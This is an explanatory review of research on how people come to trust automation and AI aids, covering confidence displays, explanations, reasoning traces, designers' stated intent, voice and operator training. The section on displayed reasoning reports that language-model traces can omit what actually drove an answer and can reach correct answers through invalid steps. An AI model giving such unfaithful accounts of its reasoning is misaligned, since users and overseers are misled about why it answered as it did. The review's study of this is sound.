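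The study measured discrimination with a statistic called AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Most of the useful signal in the models' internal confidence about which answers to doubt therefore never reached the reader.

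In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and opened them with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each question appeared with every style, whatever the model's internal confidence, so the wording had no connection to accuracy and could only raise or lower trust. People had much more confidence in answers that sounded sure. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for only a statement of confidence.

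A further analysis included only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it only simulates a model whose wording always matches its confidence. No participant used such a model, and over a longer period people might learn to take "I am not sure" more seriously, or to skip over it.

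When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants made better judgments, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. This is probably because most of them knew little about the subjects. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model may be wrong would be more useful to people who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

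All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones get far more of such questions right. But a model can become more accurate without becoming much better at identifying its remaining errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collected published AUC values for language models answering realistic factual questions and found that most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. It also estimated that, with AUCs in this range, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to get its error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. Out of 100 questions, a user would get fewer than 40 answers. Different wording or graphics cannot fix this, because the confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

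## Does showing how a system reaches its answer help?

Showing how a system reaches its answer can help people catch its errors, but mainly when it makes the answer quicker to check than to work out from scratch. In many experiments it didn't make checking quicker, and people accepted more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The idea behind the guideline is sound. A low confidence score gives the dispatcher a reason to doubt a route but doesn't show what might be wrong with it. She can compare an intermediate result, such as the flood risk the aid assigned to each road, with what she knows. Lee and See thought designers could convey a system's capabilities either by showing more clearly how it works or by simplifying its algorithms.

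### What an intermediate result looks like

A rule-based planner follows rules that people wrote, such as "exclude any road that flooded in the past day" and "choose the fastest remaining route". Its intermediate results are the routes left after each rule and the reason it excluded each of the others. For the dispatcher to understand these results, the display has to use road names instead of numbered map segments and state the rules in words she would use. She might then notice that the planner excluded the ridge road because of a flood report she knows to be wrong. She can take the display literally because the reason it shows is the reason the planner excluded the road.

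A statistical classifier sorts cases into categories using numbers it learned from past data. Suppose one predicts whether a delivery will be late. It multiplies 40 kilometres of unpaved road by a weight of 0.05 to get 2, multiplies 10 millimetres of rain by 0.1 to get 1, and subtracts a fixed 2. The total of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of a late delivery. The intermediate results are the contributions of road and rain, which show a dispatcher that the road matters twice as much here. But she also has to understand that a weight reflects patterns in past data, including overlaps between features, so it can look wrong when it isn't. One model of apartment prices gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because it counted bedrooms separately. Large neural networks have too many weights to display, so designers often show a simplified approximation, such as the words in a text that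 most influenced the result.

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents this reasoning trace as a sequence of sentences, separate from the final answer. Each sentence is a possible intermediate result, and most are easy to read. But a trace can be long and repetitive, so a comprehensible display has to help the user find the steps the answer depends on. The trace also has to reflect what actually produced the answer, and nobody can assume it does, because the model generated the trace too.

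### Explaining why an aid might err

An explanation can make people trust a poor system. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with the help of an automated aid. At first, participants considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

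According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, participants viewed 200 slides, and the researchers described the aid as a "contrast detector". One version made half as many errors as participants had made in an earlier experiment, and another made twice as many. This difference in quality makes the result troubling. If a participant would misjudge 20 slides in 100 on her own, the better aid would misjudge 10 and the worse one 40. Relying more on the better aid could prevent up to 10 of her errors, but relying more on the worse one could add up to 20.

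Some later researchers have read the result more favourably, as evidence that explaining an aid's weaknesses leads to more appropriate reliance. That is true only for the good aid, where the explanation kept people from rejecting it over a few visible mistakes. Knowing the general reason for errors also gives people little help with a particular case. Someone who knows that the aid detects contrast might be suspicious of a dark shadow, but she still doesn't know how often shadows cause it to make errors.

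### Making the limits of cruise control visible

A continuous display of what a system is doing, and how close it is to its limits, can be more useful than a general explanation. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed such a display for a system that keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead. Their simulated system used at most 33% of the car's braking power. If the lead car braked harder than that, the driver had to step in.

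The display showed the quantities that matter for following a car as a single shape. One is time headway, the distance to the lead car divided by the driver's own speed. Another is time to collision, the distance divided by the difference between the two cars' speeds. A driver going 20 metres a second, 30 metres behind the lead car, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the lead car slows to 14 metres a second, the time to collision is 5 seconds. The shape moved down the screen as headway fell, grew taller as the time to collision shortened, and grew wider as the driver closed in faster. It was a triangle while the driver was catching up or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the lead car pulled away. Dashed lines marked the system's braking limit.

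Twenty-four drivers were randomly assigned to drive with or without the display. In heavy traffic, drivers with the display braked more often when the system reached its limit. They also reacted equally fast to small and large failures, whereas drivers without it reacted more slowly as the failures grew. Drivers with the display had no collisions. The others had five in total, but that is a small number and one driver may have had more than one. The display didn't seem to overload drivers. In rain, drivers with it answered spoken questions about restaurants in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it.

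In rain, the display did not improve drivers' responses to failures. When rain blinded the radar, the shape froze and its colour faded from yellow to grey. Seppelt and Lee thought the fading had made the freezing harder to notice. This is weak evidence against Lee and See's earlier suggestion that designers might degrade a display's image when a system becomes less capable. However, drivers mostly switched the system off in the rain, so they experienced few failures in which the display could have helped.

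The result in traffic is some of the best evidence for the guideline, because the display affected when drivers took over from the system. But drivers with the display also kept a more consistent distance when they drove manually, so it may have worked partly by giving them a better view of the car ahead, which would not require understanding the automation. Each drive with the system also included up to 44 failures in 20 minutes, far more than anyone would meet on a real road. Seppelt and Lee compared their display with no display, so the experiment did not test their suggestion that informing drivers may work better than warning them.

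### Is a simpler system worth some loss of capability?

Lee and See advise simplifying algorithms, but a simpler system may perform worse. Suppose a system is right in a share *A* of cases. Its user corrects its errors in a share *c* of all cases and overrides good advice in a share *w*. Together they are right in a share *A* + *c* − *w* of cases, so a simpler system is worth choosing only if it increases *c* − *w* by more than it reduces *A*. In the earlier example of the two routing aids, the simpler one was right five fewer times in 100, but the dispatcher's corrections gained seven, so together they were right two more times in 100.

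*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct a model more successfully when it is simple and visible. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

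Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed that model's, although they would have done better to follow them. On average, participants made the model's predictions worse by adjusting them, so *w* outweighed *c* in the formula.

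More surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected its overestimates for unusual apartments less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and did not use the number of bedrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment of 350 square feet with three bathrooms, it would add $1.05 million for the bathrooms and only $350,000 for the floor area. People who could see the weights had the information to spot this mistake.

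Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the experiment without this effect, participants had estimated every price before they saw the model. In the final experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

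These experiments don't settle the trade-off, because no participant had to choose between a weak system they understood and a strong one they didn't. But they do undermine the assumption that seeing a simple model's workings helps people correct it. If it doesn't, designers who give up capability for simplicity don't make the model easier to correct in return. A simple model need not be weaker, though. The two-feature model was almost as accurate as the eight-feature model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several other cases where simple models matched complex ones.

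Simplicity also helped the researchers, who could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms and used this to invent the apartments it mispriced. Finding the same fault in a black box would have taken much more testing. So visible workings may be most useful to people who inspect a system before anyone uses it, when they have time to look for weaknesses and no particular case to decide.

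Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can judge a system without understanding how it works, by running it on whatever inputs they like and observing what it does. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients gradually come to trust their pacemakers. A weak but transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one, and people must also decide whether to trust the explanation itself.

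This is a good argument for putting past performance ahead of process when a system does the same job repeatedly. It is weaker when the situation is new, since a record of city deliveries is a poor guide to performance on mountain roads. Shen accepts that understanding a model can help when test data are scarce or when nobody has specified exactly what the system should do. Lee and See thought trust mattered most in much the same conditions.

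### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

By 2020 many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized this evidence because the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than the people. In one study of detecting deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. People in such studies could have done better just by agreeing with the AI more often, and better still by accepting all its advice.

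Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

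The AI's help improved decisions, but adding explanations brought no significant further benefit on any task. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw its advice and confidence were right 89% of the time. With an explanation as well, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

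The researchers also tried explaining only the AI's preferred answer when its confidence was high, and adding the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations but didn't make their final decisions significantly more accurate, perhaps because a person who suspects an answer is wrong still has to find the right one.

Participants' own accounts suggest that few used the explanations to check the AI. Of those whose descriptions the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% described using them to judge the AI's reasoning. More people (9%) used the highlights to skim the review faster, which saves effort but makes it easier to miss a sentence that contradicts the AI. People also rated the AI's help as more useful when an expert had written the explanations, although their decisions were no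 better, so their ratings were a misleading guide to whether those explanations improved decisions.

More recent work hasn't overturned this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2026 experiment described earlier, written explanations slightly improved overall reliance but didn't make people better at correcting wrong advice. Explanations added little for Bansal and colleagues' participants, who already had confidence scores, but the experiment didn't test how explanations affect people who have no other way to judge an answer.

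### The cost of checking

These disappointing results may be partly because reading an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain. If checking is nearly as hard as solving the problem, many will reasonably skip it. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighting a few words could hardly have saved them much.

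Suppose a routing aid is wrong once in 10 trips, and each wrong route delays a delivery by an hour. A dispatcher who accepts its advice unchecked loses an average of six minutes per trip. Planning each route herself would take 20 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile. But suppose the aid also shows a list of road closures that lets her find any error in two minutes. She would then spend an average of four minutes per trip, including the 20 minutes to plan a new route whenever she finds an error, so checking would save her two minutes per trip.

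If the aid improves until it is wrong only once in 50 trips, people lose an average of 1.2 minutes per trip by accepting everything and 2.4 by checking. The same display is then no longer worth reading unless the mistakes have become more serious. This may become a bigger problem for process displays as systems become more reliable and people have less reason to look at them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. A maze suits the argument because following a proposed path is much easier than finding one. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier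 to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right, which suggests that they had been choosing how much effort to put in rather than simply being overawed by the AI. In the last study, participants placed a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

This is the most encouraging evidence for showing intermediate results, and it fits several of the other findings. The message about unusual apartments directed people to the one comparison that mattered, so they could check it quickly. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may be another example. When the AI was wrong, explaining its preferred answer made people about 5% more accurate on the book reviews but less accurate on the other two tasks. People could easily recognise most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews unaided.

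But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen. A manager can't check a prediction that a job applicant will do well in the same way. Making people think harder isn't an easy substitute. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which designers forced participants to engage with the problem, for example by making them wait for the explanation. Participants accepted less of the wrong advice, but also less of the right advice.

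### Reasoning that users can read

Many chatbots now show users some of the reasoning that comes before an answer, often in shortened form. This seems to put Lee and See's guideline into practice, and it might help people notice errors, since the reasoning can contain doubts, self-corrections and contradictions. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how seeing this reasoning affects people who know something the AI doesn't.

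Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. A formula used ratings of education, experience and personality fit to determine whether each candidate was a good hire, with personality fit counting the most. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wasn't given the personality rating. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates either, but they did for the next 20, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Others saw either a brief version of its reasoning or an extensive one, which reached the same recommendation by three different paths.

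| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, as they should have. But those who could read its reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from the extra information. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as extensive reasoning. Having people decide before they saw the advice didn't prevent this problem, although it may have helped in the apartment experiment.

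The smaller gains may slightly overstate the harm of showing the AI's reasoning. Seeing it made people a little more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was sensible, which left them less room to improve later. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and they never learned whether their decisions were right.

The result makes sense because the trace didn't make the AI's answer easier to check. It covered education and experience, which gave participants nothing with which to judge the effect of personality. A different intermediate result, such as a numerical score based on education and experience, might have helped, because a manager could have raised or lowered it according to the candidate's personality rating. The experiment didn't test this, but such a score would be closer to what Lee and See recommended than a persuasive account of why the AI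 preferred a candidate.

Raw traces may also suit readers poorly because developers train models to produce them for another purpose. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) describes four user studies of traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, along with short summaries and explanations written after the answer. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as thought, reports that R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training other models to get right answers, but people rated them lowest for interpretability and predictability. A designer who wants people to follow a model's reasoning will therefore probably have to show them something other than the raw trace, and make sure it is accurate. Selecting what people see becomes even more important when AI agents leave records of hours of work.

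### When the displayed reasoning leaves something out

A trace can also omit what led to the answer. *Position* lists several papers that found traces to be unreliable indicators of a model's internal computation. For example, a chatbot might recommend the valley road because the dispatcher said she liked it, but mention only distance and traffic in its trace. She could check every sentence, find no mistake and still not learn why she got that answer.

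Training does not necessarily prevent a model from giving a correct answer with invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers reward models for reasoning traces that lead to correct answers, without requiring each trace to validly derive its answer. A program also cannot mechanically check reasoning in ordinary language, so the researchers used artificial school mathematics problems. They knew every quantity in these problems and how it depended on the others, which let a program check the model's steps.

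Lee and See assumed in their guideline that intermediate results are part of the process that produces the answer. That is true of a planner's list of excluded roads, but designers can't assume it of a language model's explanation of how it reached its answer. They would do better to show results that users can check independently, such as a calculation, a quoted passage with its source, or the output of a program that the model ran. The dispatcher can confirm that a bridge is closed whether or not the closure influenced the model. If she finds a mistake in the trace, she has reason to investigate the route but not yet to reject it, since a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps.

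## How can a designer's intent be conveyed to users?

Designers can convey their intent by stating what they built a system to do and the conditions in which they expect it to work, in terms that users can compare with their own task. But people also infer a system's purpose from its name, advertising and even its voice, and these may influence them more than a careful statement in a manual. Some evidence suggests that stated intent affects how much people trust a system at first, but there is much less evidence that it helps them rely on the system at the right times.

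### Three meanings of purpose

"Purpose" can mean why somebody built a system, the range of conditions they built it for, or its current goal. The routing aid has all three, and the dispatcher can be wrong about each separately.

| Meaning | For the routing aid | Mistake the dispatcher could avoid by knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Why somebody built it | To save a parcel company fuel | Expecting it to put speed first |
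| Conditions it was built for | Small vans on paved roads | Using it for a heavy truck on a mountain track |
| Current goal | Cheapest route to the clinic | Following a slow route when the supplies are urgent |

Lee and See's guideline concerns what the designers wanted and the conditions they planned for, because they defined purpose as how far people are using the automation within the designers' intent. Neither changes much from day to day, so a manual or a label can state them. The current goal, however, can change with every job. If a colleague set the aid to "cheapest" yesterday and forgot to change it back, the dispatcher can find out only from the display.

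*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a 2013 scheme by Lyons that makes a similar distinction for robots. One part covers why people created the robot, and another covers its goals and its progress towards them. Lyons also thought operators should know about intentions they might not welcome. For example, if a robot can override a human order, its operator should know this beforehand and understand when and why it happens. The SAT model, a later scheme for deciding what a display should show, uses "purpose" to mean the agent's current goal. Two designers can therefore both follow advice to "show the purpose" and build quite different displays.

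### What a written description can do

Lee and See's main evidence that designers should state a system's purpose came from a study of a milk plant. Muir and Moray had operators rate the pump's predictability, its dependability and their faith that it would cope with situations they had not yet seen, and checked which rating best predicted overall trust at different times. Faith was the best predictor at first, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

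Lee and See thought this was because the operators had at first seen almost nothing of the pump's performance but had read a description of the automation's purpose. The workers Zuboff studied in computerised plants developed trust in the opposite order, starting with trial and error, then coming to understand the technology, and finally having faith in it. Lee and See therefore treated performance, process and purpose as kinds of information that people can acquire in any order. They saw a parallel in temporary teams, whose members have to trust each other before they have any shared history.

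If they were right, designers can partly choose what early trust is based on. New users who get only a statement of purpose will judge the system by that statement, but designers can also give them test results to use from the first day. The statement needs to be accurate because new users have little experience with which to correct it.

The experiments provide only limited evidence for written descriptions. Muir and Moray varied the pump's faults and the accuracy of its display, but not the description, so their results can't show how much faith operators would have had without one. To measure faith, they asked operators how well the pump would cope with other conditions in the future, a question operators could answer without thinking about the designers.

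Jieun Lee's repetition of the experiment also failed to find the same order. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. After operators first used the automatic pump, their ratings of dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45% for faith. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only nine people and their ratings tended to rise and fall together. In a later study with engineering students, dependability was again usually the best predictor, but faith was the best when participants felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. This doesn't fit a fixed series of stages either, so the evidence supports Lee and See's broader conclusion better than the particular result they were explaining.

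The content of a description also affects trust. Jieun Lee cites an experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which drivers who read about potentially critical situations initially trusted an automated driving system less. In another experiment, by Hergeth and colleagues, explaining the system's limits had a similar early effect, although the wider research on prior information is divided. If a system has serious limits, its designer may want users to trust it less at first.

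### Systems that share the user's goals

A driver may care more about whether a system's priorities match her own than about why a company built it. Verberne, Ham and Midden tested this with 61 people in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*. Participants first ranked three driving goals: comfort, energy efficiency and speed. Half then read descriptions of adaptive cruise control systems with the same ranking, and the other half read about systems with the reverse ranking.

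People who shared the systems' goals rated them 4.40 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.95 among those who didn't. This difference was statistically significant under a one-tailed test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss significance under the more usual two-tailed test. The effect on how acceptable people found the systems was clearer, with ratings of 0.58 among those who shared the goals and −0.10 among those who didn't, on a scale from −2 to 2.

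This experiment repeated one that the same researchers published in 2012, which also found more trust in systems with shared goals. Safety was one of the goals in the 2012 experiment, so participants might simply have preferred a safe car to an unsafe one. The second experiment left safety out, and the effect remained.

Some of this difference is appropriate, since someone who wants to save fuel has less reason to trust a system that prioritizes speed. But the participants never drove with any of the systems. They learned the systems' priorities from researchers, who had no reason to flatter them, whereas a manufacturer could tell every customer that its car matches their priorities.

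The experiment also compared kinds of automation. A system that controlled the car's speed and told the driver what it was doing scored 4.10, while one that controlled the speed without telling the driver scored 3.65. Keeping the driver informed therefore made about as much difference as sharing the driver's goals, and it would be harder for a manufacturer to fake than shared goals.

### Where developers state their intent now

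Many AI developers publish a model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and usually has a section on intended use. "Model Cards for Model Reporting," which proposed the format in 2019, asks developers to name the main intended uses and users, and any uses that are out of scope. This covers the first two meanings of purpose. But engineers deciding whether to adopt the model are the most likely to read its card. A dispatcher using a product that somebody else built on the model may never see it.

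Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires similar information for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must supply organisations that use the system with instructions covering its intended purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for most of them. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's promotional and sales material as well as its instructions. This should make it harder for a company to advertise a system for one use and then point to a manual describing a narrower one.

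OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are a different kind of statement of intent. They set out how the companies want their models to behave, including what a model should do when instructions conflict and when it should refuse. Anyone can read some of the designers' intentions directly in these documents. However, they are long, and Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude itself, for use in training. They also describe the developers' aims, which the models may not meet. A user who learns that a company wants its assistant to admit uncertainty still doesn't know how often it does so, or how well it answers questions about tax law.

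In the experiments on written descriptions, researchers showed every participant the text. Outside the laboratory, designers can't count on users seeing a description, and many people will know a product mainly by its name and advertising.

### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. A ship's autopilot also needs supervision, as the grounding of the Royal Majesty showed. Someone who knows this could understand the name "Autopilot" correctly, but others might think the car can drive itself.

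The marketing went further than the name. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), from May 2021 Tesla advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department objected that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still could not in 2026. A driver deciding whether to take her eyes off the road needs to know what the system is for today. Tesla's sentence may have sincerely described what its engineers hoped to build, but a statement of ambition can easily mislead her about the system's current purpose.

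The DMV formally accused Tesla of false advertising in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the department had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and had implicitly approved both. Tesla also argued that the accusations violated its right to free speech.

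In December 2025 the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to the ruling quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

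Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars there. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has also sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In several European markets it now calls Full Self-Driving "Assisted Driving", according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026). Regulators there had considered the old name misleading because the driver has to supervise constantly and remains responsible. The new name is much closer to what Lee and See recommended, since it at least makes clear that the system only assists the driver.

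Tesla did better in a separate case brought by its customers. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian buyers sue together over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claims were false, and the case continues. The drivers have since asked the full court to let them go ahead as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

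Publishing a designer's intent may not convey it to every user. The judges said the buyers had not shown that all of them had been exposed to a claim on Tesla's website that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. If a company can't be assumed to have reached all its customers with a major selling point, it has probably reached fewer of them with a section on intended use.

None of these rulings measured how drivers behaved. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Jieun Lee reviews, drivers who were introduced to an automated driving system in a way that encouraged trust relied on it more and paid less attention than other drivers. An aid's reputation also affected some answers in Spain and Bliss's experiment. So a system's name could plausibly affect how people drive, but these experiments tested longer descriptions.

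### Voices and other human-like features

Human-like features can also affect what people believe about a system's purpose, because a machine that speaks can seem to have goodwill and motives of its own. This is a good reason to follow Lee and See's advice to evaluate such features carefully.

Some of the research Lee and See reviewed aimed to maximise trust. Its recommendations included matching a voice's speed, intonation and pitch to the user and the content, and building conversational partners that use the social cues of face-to-face talk. A designer who follows this advice without asking whether the system deserves more trust goes against Lee and See's first guideline, which is to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

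Small changes in wording can have similar effects. Computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant people, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. People may also obey a command when they would not act on the same information stated as a fact. If the routing aid announces "Take the valley road", the dispatcher may simply comply, but if it displays "The valley road is 12 minutes shorter", she can weigh the time saved against the risk of flooding.

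An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan suggests that people may treat a partner differently if they think it is human. Participants running a simulated milk plant could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Their decision to hand over control was more closely related to their trust when they thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was human, they also delegated more if they believed other people considered them untrustworthy.

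The researchers suggested that operators may feel ultimately responsible when working with a machine but share the responsibility when working with a person. If a friendly assistant gives users even some of that sense of shared responsibility, they might check its work less. This is speculative, because Lewandowsky's participants thought they had a real colleague, whereas people using a chatbot usually know it is a machine. Trust also fell quickly in both conditions when the pump performed badly, so believing a person was in charge did not preserve it for long.

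Careful evaluation matters more for chatbots, because people use them through conversation and a confident phrase alone can raise trust, as it did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A designer can follow Lee and See's advice by testing the same system with and without a human-like feature and counting right and wrong advice separately.

Suppose the dispatcher sees 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and always finds the right answer when she overrides a wrong one. With a plain text display, she accepts 64 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, so she makes 76 right decisions. With a warm voice, she accepts 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, so she makes 78 right decisions. The voice slightly improves the total, but she catches only 6 of the 20 errors instead of 12. She is better off with the text if a wrong route can strand a truck in a flood and overriding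 a right one adds ten minutes.

### When a system has no single purpose

A general-purpose assistant may draft letters, explain test results and write code, so it has no single intended use. Its developer can accurately say that it is meant to help people with whatever they ask. That description explains why the company built it, but doesn't give the dispatcher a range of conditions to compare with her trip.

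A specialist label may increase users' trust without improving the product, and companies may be tempted to rely on one. Lee and See cite research in which people thought a news-only television set had better content than one that offered a variety of programmes. Users might likewise trust a "logistics expert" more than a general assistant, even if the two were the same model under different names. Companies that present a product as having a narrow purpose should therefore test it for that purpose.

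Developers can convey intent by listing unsuitable uses. This can work well when the items are concrete, such as "does not know about today's road closures". But no developer can foresee everything people will try, and users may assume that anything missing from the list is fine. Developers also need to separate uses they forbid from uses the system handles badly. For example, a student can't tell from a ban on helping with weapons whether the assistant is reliable at chemistry.

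Companies that build specific products on a general model can more easily state a purpose. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to tell these companies which tasks the model is intended for and which uses are acceptable. A company selling a routing product can then test it on particular vehicles and roads and tell dispatchers which ones it covers. This fits Lee and See's suggestion that people may need specific information about each part of a system to trust its functions separately.

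Another option is to state the purpose of each task as it comes up. Before planning a route, the assistant might write that it is looking for the fastest way to the clinic for a loaded truck, and that it assumes all the bridges are open. The dispatcher can check this in a few seconds, and if she knows a bridge is closed, she can correct the assumption before she sees a route.

However, a statement like this conveys the current goal, the third meaning of purpose, which Lee and See's guideline leaves out. It doesn't tell the dispatcher whether anyone designed or tested the assistant for mountain roads. The model also writes the statement itself, so the statement may be incomplete in the same way as a reasoning trace. The dispatcher still needs the people who built and tested the product to tell her where it works.

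## What should operators be taught, and does the training work?

Operators should learn how reliable a system is in different situations, how it works, what it is for and how it fails. Training on these points can change what people do, but the effect is often narrow. People who have seen a system fail in one way tend to watch for that failure and not for others. A warning without practice changes behavior less, and people forget limits they never run into.

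### What the training should contain

Lee and See wanted operators to learn a system's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour, its intended use, and how situations change what it can do. A trainer could tell the dispatcher that the routing aid is usually on time but does badly in heavy rain because its flood reports are a day old. The reason is worth teaching too, because she can apply it to cases the trainer never mentioned. If a landslide closed a road this morning, she can guess that the closure isn't in the aid's data yet.

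The list leaves out the operator's own ability, which she also needs to know when deciding whether to rely on the aid. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed equally well. Someone with that bias could learn everything about the aid and still override it too often. In another study they cite, students were more confident in themselves than pilots were, and less willing to hand tasks to automation, apparently because the pilots knew the automation better. A trainer could have the dispatcher plan 50 routes by hand and then show her how many were right.

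### Telling controllers where a tool is weak

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested the advice about situations on air traffic controllers. The controllers used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on conflicting paths in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group received a small amount of training in which they learned that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

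The trained controllers appropriately trusted the tool less in free flight, but they performed no better overall than the untrained group. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more false ones, so the training seems to have made them more willing to report conflicts without making them better at recognising real ones. Knowing that their aid was unreliable had a similar effect on soldiers in the combat identification experiments.

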